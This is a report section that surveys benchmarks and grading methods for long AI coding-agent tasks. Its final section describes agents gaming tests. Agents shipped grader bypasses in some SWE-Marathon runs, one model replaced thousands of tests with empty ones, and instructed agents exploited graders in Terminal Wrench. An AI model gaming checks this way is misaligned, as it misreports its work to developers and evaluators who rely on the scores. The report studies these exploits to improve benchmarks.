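Most of the projects above are public or modelled on public software, and their requests are tidier than those engineers get at work. The company Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses to get closer to ordinary work. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from products in use, including an events app with more than 200,000 users.

In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some of the businesses that use it set their own tax rate, others want an outside tax service to calculate the rate from the buyer's address, and others charge no tax. Some customers are always exempt. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent gets the company's code, simulated versions of the tax service and the accounts database, and a paragraph that describes all this in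 business terms. It has to work out where to change the code.

In September 2026, Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, running each combination eight times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, succeeding in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 27 (33.8%). With only ten tasks, a single task that one model always solved and the other never did could produce a gap of eight runs, twice the gap between these two.

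The code is private, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training, but outsiders also can't check whether the tasks are fair. Fairness is a concern because Specific Labs deliberately leaves its instructions slightly incomplete. It requires that an agent could reasonably discover anything the grader checks, but engineers may disagree about what an agent could reasonably discover. Each task is also a single change, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for implementing the tax rules in a way that makes the next change harder.

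### Scores on different scales

The table compares eight of these benchmarks. Where several results are available, it gives the best.

| Benchmark | Tasks and source | Length and budget | Grader | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20, written by engineers | 27.2 million tokens on average; 2–10 hours | Hidden tests, plus an agent that tries out the interface in some tasks | Under 30% of runs (June 2026) |
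| MirrorCode | 25 existing programs | Size of the program; 10 billion tokens and 7 days on the leaderboard | Same output as the original in every test | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 (at launch, 2026) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34, from several technical fields | Up to 20 hours | Score from 0 to 100% | Average score over five runs (since September 2026) |
| RoadmapBench | 115 upgrades of 17 projects | Median of 3,700 changed lines; 2 hours | Tests for each feature | 39.1% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) |
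| Multi-step SWE | 69 chains from standards, releases and existing code | 5–15 requests; 10–60 hours | Mostly hidden tests after each request | 18.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) |
| StaminaBench | 20 generated scenarios | 100 requests; no retries in the result shown | Generated tests after each request | 6.2 requests, GLM-5 (June 2026) |
| LoopsBench | 112, from courses, projects and papers | Median dependency depth of 6 | Tests that follow the dependencies | 25.0% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) |
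| Real-SWE | 10, from private company code | Changes across several parts of a product | Checks of stated or discoverable behaviour | 38.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |

Claude Opus 4.7 appears in three rows, scoring 56% on rebuilding a program, 39.1% on upgrading one and 25.0% on work with many dependencies. These scores don't establish which kind of task is hardest, because the budget, harness and definition of success also differ between rows. RoadmapBench gives the agent two hours, while one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, longer than MirrorCode's leaderboard now allows. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the three results are also little evidence of what its agents could do at the end of 2026.

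Even the order of two models can change between benchmarks. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 38.8% to 33.8% on Real-SWE and by 17.8% to 6.9% on Multi-step SWE. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, November 2026) tested models on 100 change requests, and there GPT-6 Astra led by 63.7% to 46.5%. Real-SWE is too small to be strong evidence, but the other two gaps are large. Pigott ran every model in one harness and gave partial credit, whereas Zeng and colleagues used several harnesses and required every step to pass. Any of these differences, or the tasks themselves, could have reversed the order.

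The scoring rule can change which model ranks first, even if the tasks stay the same. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a leaderboard where each task is a series of checkpoints, each combination of model and harness gets three solve rates: strict, iso and core. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scores 14.3%, 32.1% and 70.9%, respectively. Among the top nine combinations, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, GPT-5.6 Sol the highest iso score and Claude Opus 5.5 the highest core score.

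To compare results from two benchmarks, a tester would have to run the same agent on both with the same budget and report the same kind of score. Even then, the results would show only how that agent's performance differs between the two sets of tasks. A buyer would still have to know which set is more like their own work.

### Work with a known answer

In most of these tasks, someone had already decided what the finished software should do before the agent started, and no scoring rule can change that. MirrorCode takes the required behaviour from the original programs, RoadmapBench from the next release, and Multi-step SWE from published standards or an existing system. Even StaminaBench generates its tests from a complete description.

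Designers have good reasons to build tasks from existing programs. A grader for a large program needs to check thousands of behaviours, and it can't rely on how the code is organised, because two good developers might organise it differently. Running an existing program gives the correct answer for any input with almost no extra work. Zeng and colleagues derive both the instructions and the tests from the same outside material wherever they can, which makes it less likely that a test requires something the agent couldn't have known. Much of the criticism of SWE-bench Verified concerned tests with that problem.

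Good performance on a port to another language gives little evidence that an agent can handle the work that often makes real projects long. A customer who asks for "better invoices" may not know what they want until they see a first version. Two departments may want incompatible things. A simple design may be good enough for now but hard to change next year. In these situations, an agent has to ask questions, make assumptions and revise them, and it may have to recommend building less.

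A known answer also helps the agent while it works. Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing runs of the same requests and found that the main difference was what the agents checked their code against. In one run on the internet security protocol TLS, Claude Opus 5.5 set up an established test suite for the protocol, fixed the bugs it revealed, and passed. In another, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against one existing implementation and failed. Agents that wrote their own tests often built their misunderstandings into them. These examples come from selected runs, but they suggest that agents would do worse on work that has no independent check.

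The benchmarks might also underrate agents. A customer might accept gotree without one obscure date command, and could tell an agent that had misread a requirement to try again. An agent that can choose what to build can avoid features it can't build well. But the originals are mostly public, so models may remember parts of them, which would raise their scores. The net effect could go either way, and no benchmark described here measures it, because that would require the same agents to attempt comparable work with and without a settled answer.

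The bias matters less to a company moving an old web application to a current framework, because it has a working original and can insist that the new version behave the same way. The migration tasks in Multi-step SWE are a fairly close match for that work. A start-up that wants a new product would learn more from Real-SWE, whose invoice task at least describes a business problem and leaves the agent to find the technical one, although the rules for each business are already decided.

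The tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE had no ready-made answer, so practising engineers wrote each change request, in a median of 148 words, along with a reference solution and a grader designed for that task. Nearly half the tasks also include alternative, lazy or deliberately misleading solutions, to check that the grader accepts and rejects the right ones. The reference solutions change a median of 471 lines, about an eighth of the RoadmapBench figure. Requests of that size could be joined into longer projects, but the engineers would then have to write a grader that still works after the agent has made several design decisions they did not foresee.

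## Automatic grading of large pieces of work

A person can't read tens of thousands of lines of code after every run, so benchmarks for long sessions mostly use software to score the work. SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks use most of the current automatic grading methods, often several on the same task. These graders test what the finished program does, but human reviewers are needed to judge whether another developer could maintain the code.

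### What each grader checks

The simplest method is a large set of hidden tests. In one SWE-Marathon task, the agent rewrites Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, in the language Rust. The grader runs about 3,600 tests, and the rewrite passes only if at least 3,000 succeed and none fails.

Tests cover only the behaviour that their author thought of, so a faulty program can pass. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon and SWE-bench Verified. For each run, a model looked for requirements that the agent might have missed and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the agent only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the agent's program failed it, and a second model agreed that the instructions required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs were wrong, and the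 overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. One agent, for example, added a way to overwrite selected items in a list, but its code failed when the new values came from the same list, a case the official tests did not cover. The audit looked only at passing runs, so the 33.2% does not count correct programs that the tests wrongly rejected.

When the task is to copy existing software, the grader can compare the copy's output with the original's, as in MirrorCode. One SWE-Marathon task is to port a blog program of about 4,000 lines from Ruby to Rust. A character-by-character comparison would fail a correct port whenever two pages showed different times, so the grader strips out fields that change from run to run and compares the structure of the web pages. Ignoring more differences makes the grader less likely to fail a correct port but more likely to miss real errors. A port that fixes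 a bug in the original can also fail, because its output no longer matches.

Graders use performance thresholds when a program must be fast or small as well as correct. In one task, the agent speeds up a calculation from AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Its code must first give the right answers in 20 cases. The grader then times it on ten kinds of input, and the median time for each kind must not exceed 10,400 microseconds. Timings vary a little between runs, so a program close to the limit may pass in one run and fail in another. Another task avoids this problem by counting clock cycles in a simulated processor.

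Graders can also run the finished program on inputs that the agent has never seen. For the blog port, these are 2,000 recorded requests. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench generates harder inputs during grading, with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. A program that works only on the visible examples will fail, but a sensible program may also fail if nothing in the instructions suggested that such inputs would occur.

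Three SWE-Marathon tasks, which involve building copies of Slack, Excel and the social network Mastodon, also require a usable interface. A model opens the finished program in a browser, tries actions such as signing up or sending a message, and records what happens. A separate judge then scores the record against a list of criteria. In one run, the Slack copy passed its backend tests, but the browser check showed that users couldn't get past the registration window.

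For these tasks, Desai and colleagues count the lower of the two scores, so a good backend can't make up for an unusable interface. An average would have given the Slack copy about half marks, even though nobody could enter it. But a mistake by either grader can fail a good program. If each independently rejected 5% of good programs, together they would reject nearly 10%.

### The specification dilemma

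Hidden tests may require details that the instructions never mention, like the function name in the pylint problem from SWE-bench Verified. Fuller instructions, like RoadmapBench's roadmaps, reduce this risk but leave the agent less of the design to do. This specification dilemma gets worse as projects grow. If a grader makes 300 checks, and a good program has an independent 0.5% chance of failing each one because of a reasonable design choice, only about 22% of good programs will pass them all.

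Even small tasks often have tests that would reject a reasonable fix. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In one Django issue, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the issue. It therefore rejects a fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

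Loosening the tests to fix this problem can let wrong answers through. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged SWE-bench Verified tests, 61% of 2,186 previously rejected solutions passed. They also had it loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the rejected solutions to those tasks passed too, so some of the 61% are probably wrong. In one pylint task, the loosened test accepted any absolute file path containing the tool's name, including incorrect ones.

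Longer instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. SWE-bench Pro gives agents more of the names and messages that its tests require, yet Aggarwal and Hu flagged more of its tasks. The comparison is uncertain because they could not measure how often the judges wrongly flagged a Pro task.

A working reference solution doesn't prove that a task is fair. *SETA* (2026) gives the example of a script that had to produce a report in a structured format. The instructions described the report in ordinary words, while the tests required four exact names or values. In all five runs, GPT-5.4 used other names or values and failed the same two tests. The reference solution passed because the agent that wrote it had also written the tests.

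*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay based on experience with hundreds of Terminal-Bench tasks, describes a better check. The designer temporarily adds hints to the instructions, including the method to use. If a well-guided agent still fails, the grader is suspect. If one extra sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the task was mostly testing whether the agent knew what that sentence says. Bercovich has seen task writers start with instructions that work and delete words until agents fail.

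Bercovich would usually make the instructions more specific rather than make the tests more lenient, because good graders are harder to write. That may take one sentence for a bug fix, but it could take many pages for a whole product, and each page would contain some of the decisions that a long task should leave to the agent.

SWE-Marathon partly solves this problem in two ways. Its visible tests let the agent discover required details, as a developer would, and some tasks rely on an existing public interface. In the payments task, the grader connects the official Stripe software library to the agent's program, so the program must use the names and formats in Stripe's documentation. The instructions can therefore be fairly short even though the tests are strict, but only because the product imitates one that already exists.

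### All-or-nothing and partial credit

In one SWE-Marathon run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a C compiler that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests. It submitted the compiler without fixing the two failures and scored zero.

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives partial credit instead. Li and colleagues divide each task into subtasks and score each one from 0 to 1. Some subtasks are simply pass or fail, such as whether a service responds. Others have a sliding scale, such as how closely a result matches a published figure, or count the share of game levels completed. If subtask k has score rₖ and weight wₖ, the score for the task is the weighted average:

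R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights are equal by default, though the final goal can count for more. A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

Of 782 runs by 17 models, 6.4% scored 0.95 or higher and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The remaining 62.8% fell in between, and an all-or-nothing rule would count them as complete failures. Ten of the models never got a perfect score on any task, so a rule that requires one can't rank them against each other.

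Partial credit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents attempt four tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Task 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Task 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Task 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Tasks solved | 50% | 0% |

Agent A solves more tasks, but Agent B has the higher average score. A buyer who wants finished programs should prefer A. A company whose engineers will complete the work might prefer B if the missing parts are easy to find and fix.

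A partial score doesn't show whether the finished parts are useful. Suppose an agent has to move an invoicing program to a new database. It gets one point each for creating the tables, copying the customers, copying the invoices and switching the program over, and two points if every report still shows the right totals. An agent that stops after copying the invoices scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5, but the program still uses the old database and the customer has gained nothing. Raising the last item to 12 points would cut the score to 3 out of 16, or 0.19, but the grade would then depend mostly on that check, much as it does under an all-or-nothing rule.

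The 0.95 threshold has a similar weakness. In a task with 20 equally weighted subtasks, an agent can fail any one of them and still get credit for a solution, whether the failure misplaces a heading or loses customer data.

Li and colleagues found 90 runs with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, nearly twice as many as the 50 that counted as solved. In 14 runs the agent stopped by itself after reaching at least 0.75, which they attribute to the agent checking its own work poorly. Half of these runs may have another explanation. They came from seven different models working on the same legal task, which all stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Bercovich considers it a warning sign when several agents converge on the same wrong answer. If these seven models did that, the instructions may have left out something the grader required.

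### Where runs stall

Partial scores may also show how far agents get before they fail. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun et al., 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks drawn from university assignments and real work, averaging more than 15,000 lines of code per task. Its step score is the share of required steps that the agent completes. In the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 tied for the highest pass rate, at 16.7%. Opus 4.6's step score was below 30% in 38.3% of its runs and between 80% and 100% in only 11.7%.

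For all nine models, the largest group of runs scored below 30%. Feng and colleagues write that the majority of tasks stall there, but this is true only for the three open-weight models and, narrowly, GPT-5.2-Codex. They conclude that agents often fail early, which is plausible where each step depends on the one before. But an agent could also score low by completing only a few scattered steps.

In a trial where people gave the agent a plan without any code, the pass rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. Poor planning at the start would explain this, but part of the gain may come from details in the plan that were missing from the instructions.

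LongCLI-Bench also tests whether features that worked before the session still work afterwards. Opus 4.6 averaged 99.1% on these checks but passed all of them in only 78.3% of runs, so it broke something in more than a fifth. For existing features, the strict score is more useful, because a high average doesn't help a customer who loses one of them.

### Model judges

Some requirements are hard to turn into tests, so benchmarks increasingly ask a model to judge them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models' judgments with human labels. The coding part contains 843 yes-or-no questions about logs of agent sessions, such as whether the agent followed a project rule. Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 came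 first with 89.4%, close to the 90.5% that human annotators scored against the final agreed labels.

That accuracy may be too low for a project with many criteria. If a program must pass ten criteria, and a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, a program that satisfies them all will pass only 35% of the time. The logs were also fairly short, averaging about 49,000 tokens. Runs on SWE-Marathon have a median of 2,347 steps, so their logs are probably much longer.

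Length seems to matter, though the evidence is indirect. The best judge scored 94.7% on research reports averaging 7,000 tokens, but those reports are also graded on different kinds of criteria. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three older models with human annotators on 200 examples. The models agreed well with the annotators on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had exhausted the machine's resources, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through the whole log.

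Models grade more accurately when asked one question at a time. When Peng, Qi and colleagues put four or five coding criteria into a single request, all six models they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer also helped, but most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because repetition can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

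Models make different mistakes as judges. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A panel might therefore do better than any single judge, but when Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on tasks with known answers, requiring both to agree gave the same error rates as using Claude alone.

Human graders are an imperfect standard for checking these judges. In Peng, Qi and colleagues' study, two groups of trained annotators disagreed on nearly 10% of the criteria across coding and research. *AgentLens* (2026) describes human grading of long coding sessions as exhausting and error-prone, and reports that in informal trials a model agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other. Still, models make some mistakes that few people would. Bercovich recalls a judge that called a task's instructions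 insufficient because a test assumed a person was under three metres tall.

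## Whether a maintainer would accept the code

In an open-source project, a programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Passing the tests is usually only one of the conditions. Suppose an agent adds credit notes to the invoicing program and every test passes. A reviewer may still find that the agent copied the rounding rules into a second file, left the manual unchanged and wrote no test for a credit note larger than its invoice. The program works today, but the next person to change the rounding rules may miss the copy, and then credit notes and invoices will differ by a penny.

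Reviewers look for mistakes that the existing tests miss. They also check whether the new tests would catch future mistakes, whether the documentation is complete, whether the code follows the project's conventions, and whether other people could easily change it later. A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands.

### METR's human reviews

METR has compared test results with human review in two studies, and agents did much worse under human review in both.

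In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged none mergeable.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and none of the four was mergeable as submitted. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other quality problems, and one didn't do the job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make them mergeable, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished. Four submissions are too few to estimate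 an acceptance rate. Even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which patches were human-written.

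The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. On average they rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of judgement. METR corrects for these rejections by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets a corrected score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores after the correction, compared with 35 points before it.

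METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, somewhat more than half the rate for human patches. The title uses "many" instead of "most" because of the correction, according to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from METR researchers.

The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial at either end of that range.

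Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient. Unlike in a real review, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents couldn't respond to comments.

Newer models may do better, since the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. The issues were small, and the human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. A long session can change thousands, which gives a reviewer far more to object to.

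### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grade

METR's method needs a maintainer to read every patch, so repeating it for each new model would be expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode, for which maintainers write down their criteria in advance and software applies them to every patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the method in June, when the benchmark had 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

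| Reviewer's question | FrontierCode's check |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests; on complex tasks, a model adapts them to the agent's function names or error wording |
| Does it build, and does the rest of the program still work? | The project's own build, formatting and test commands |
| Are the agent's own tests meaningful? | They must fail on the old code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a model's judgement |
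| Is it readable and conventional? | A model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, which prints to the standard error stream. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is correct, so it would pass a test. But if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each of these warnings. One of the blockers rejects this solution.

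As in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the task's author tests the criteria on solutions that are lazy, wrong, or unusual but valid. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ as they should.

Compared with version 1.1, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means finding problems that an agent should discover without being told. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

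Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The stricter criteria and larger tasks also separate models more clearly. Among eight models that Cognition scored on both versions, the gap between best and worst grew from 11 points to 28.

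Patches that clear every blocker can still lose points on non-blockers, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of patches clear every blocker. If those patches earned 85% of the available points on average, the share would be about 58%. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches.

A typical human contributor might also score well below 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks often revealed cases that the original change had missed. Some code that maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark, and FrontierCode's scores have no correction like METR's division by 0.68. A direct check would be to have maintainers review new patches without seeing the grades, then compare their decisions with the grades. This would be hard for outsiders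 to do because, as of June, Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks.

### Code that agents extend repeatedly

Each FrontierCode task asks for one change, so the maintainer writing the criteria has to predict which design choices will cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build on their own earlier design choices. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for 196 in all. The agent starts with an empty folder. At every checkpoint it receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation.

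In one problem, the agent has to write a program that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses its internal design. If it writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version, it will have to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint.

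Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first is structural erosion, in which more and more of the program's logic ends up in a few complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple "if" or loop. Every function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

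Suppose the invoicing program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, which gives it a mass of 12 × √36 = 72. It also has eight small functions with a mass of 9 each, or 72 together, so erosion is 72/144, or 0.50. An agent then adds support for foreign currencies by putting eight more branches and 45 more lines into the large function. Its mass rises to 20 × √81 = 180, and erosion rises to 180/252, or 0.71. If the agent instead writes two new functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 72/184, or 0.39.

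The second measure is verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Neither measure tests whether the program works. Cosmetic changes can also improve the scores, since splitting a function of complexity 12 into two arbitrary halves may bring both halves below the erosion threshold without making the code clearer.

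The 2026 results cover 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent added nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options.

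For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The human projects range from hobby programs to major frameworks, and the hobby programs score about the same as the rest, so professional polish doesn't seem to explain the difference. But the human developers were not solving the benchmark's problems, and the agents weren't told to write clean code. The paper also finds that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code, measured per checkpoint for agents and per sampled commit (a saved change) for people. That figure is less reliable because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may be a small repair.

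### Better instructions and more attempts

METR doesn't regard its results as a limit on what agents can do. It expects that better prompts would resolve many of the quality problems. Documentation and formatting, for example, are easy to ask for in a prompt. METR also points out that human developers usually get to revise their work after a review.

SlopCodeBench gives this view some support. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote cleaner code. But in most cases, quality still declined from the first checkpoint to the last. Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 wrote code that improved over time with this prompt.

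The cleaner code didn't pass more tests either. GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with the new prompt, down from 14.8%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 10.7% to 9.2% and GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at 11.2%. The drops may be exaggerated, because the higher figures come from each model's best run with the plain prompt.

General instructions also leave much to the agent's judgement. FrontierCode's prompts contain each project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, yet the best model scores below 50%. An agent told to reuse existing code still has to find the right function and recognise that it applies.

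More attempts should help if there is a way to pick out the good ones. joelbkr argues that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because they allow too little work. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, results kept improving as agents made more attempts. But the agents could typically see their scores as they worked, so software could keep the best attempt.

An agent has no score for mergeability. If 37% of its test-passing patches were acceptable and each attempt were independent, three attempts would include at least one acceptable patch 75% of the time. Somebody would still have to identify that patch, and if the maintainer does it, the agent has shifted part of its work to them. A model could choose instead, but the result would then depend on how well it predicts what the maintainer wants.

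### Code that only agents maintain

Many review standards exist because people find messy code hard to read, so some may matter less if agents do all future maintenance. METR raised this possibility in 2025, noting that models have better short-term memory than people, type faster and cost less. It considered this somewhat unlikely, because documentation, tests and clear code generally become more useful as a project grows.

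The prompt experiment on SlopCodeBench is some evidence for the argument, since cleaner code didn't improve later success. It didn't lower costs either, as GPT-5.5 cost $1.68 per checkpoint with the quality prompt and $1.51 without it. One explanation is that agents cope well with code that people would dislike. Erosion and verbosity may also be poor measures of how hard code is to change, or eight checkpoints may be too few for the damage to show. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same agent two working versions of a program, one tidy and one eroded, and asking it for the same further changes.

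The argument also covers only some of the reasons for rejecting a patch. An agent doesn't need consistent spacing and can easily read a 240-line function. But a patch that fixes only one of two identical bugs, or that breaks another feature, is faulty whether a person or an agent maintains the code. The C++ warnings are an intermediate case. An agent that later redirects them to a file could find and correct every stray line, but only if it suspects that such lines exist, and the earlier agent's tests would give it no reason to.

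## Exploited graders and remembered solutions

An agent can get a high score without doing the intended work well. It may exploit a weakness in the grader or the environment (reward hacking), or the model may have seen the task or its solution during training (contamination). Contamination was one of OpenAI's reasons for giving up SWE-bench Verified. Longer tasks make both problems worse, because a long run gives an agent more time to find a weakness in the grader, and designers build most long tasks from public software that models have probably read.

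### How many graders agents can beat

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks of command-line work and told agents to look for ways to pass without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that agents could exploit 331 of the tasks, or 17.8%. The share was 15.7% in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and at least 12.9% in each of the others. In about 62% of the successful exploits, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic.

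These agents were following instructions to cheat, so the figures show how many graders an agent can beat, not how often agents try. For that, Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 of their SWE-Marathon runs. A model read each run's log, final files and grader output and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the agent's commands and code did, whatever the agent said about them. The audit has three tiers, each of which includes the ones below it:

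| Tier | Definition | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | Suspicion of at least 0.3: the agent took some step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file | 179 (13.8%) |
| Shipped | Suspicion of at least 0.85: the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass | 132 (10.2%) |
| Successful | The agent shipped a bypass and the grader accepted it | 0 |

The graders therefore caught every exploit that the audit found. This is limited evidence of their reliability, because the audit can only find exploits that leave a trace in the log or set off one of the grader's alarms. Any other exploit would be counted as an honest pass by both the grader and the audit. Some of the 132 shipped exploits may also have failed on their own, since any shipped bypass with a score of zero counts as caught. Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds and have not measured how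 many exploits the audit misses.

GPT-5.5 shipped a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the Kubernetes port for about 25 steps, decided that the job was infeasible and arranged to replace the grader's tests with about 3,000 empty ones, but a tampering check caught this.

Desai and colleagues give three reasons why long tasks make this worse. First, agents have hours to inspect files and try shortcuts, and several of the exploits took more than 30 steps to prepare. Second, a grader with many parts has more places to attack. Third, exploits used only 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest runs used on the same task. The saving is largest where the honest work is longest, so an agent that gives up on a 10-hour job has a strong reason to try exploiting the grader.

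### Visible tests and hidden tests

An agent can also fit its program to the tests it sees without attacking anything. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test would use all three in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

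gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In the May 2026 results, which include GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The paper's more detailed analysis puts the increase at 27 points and applies it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size also predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21.

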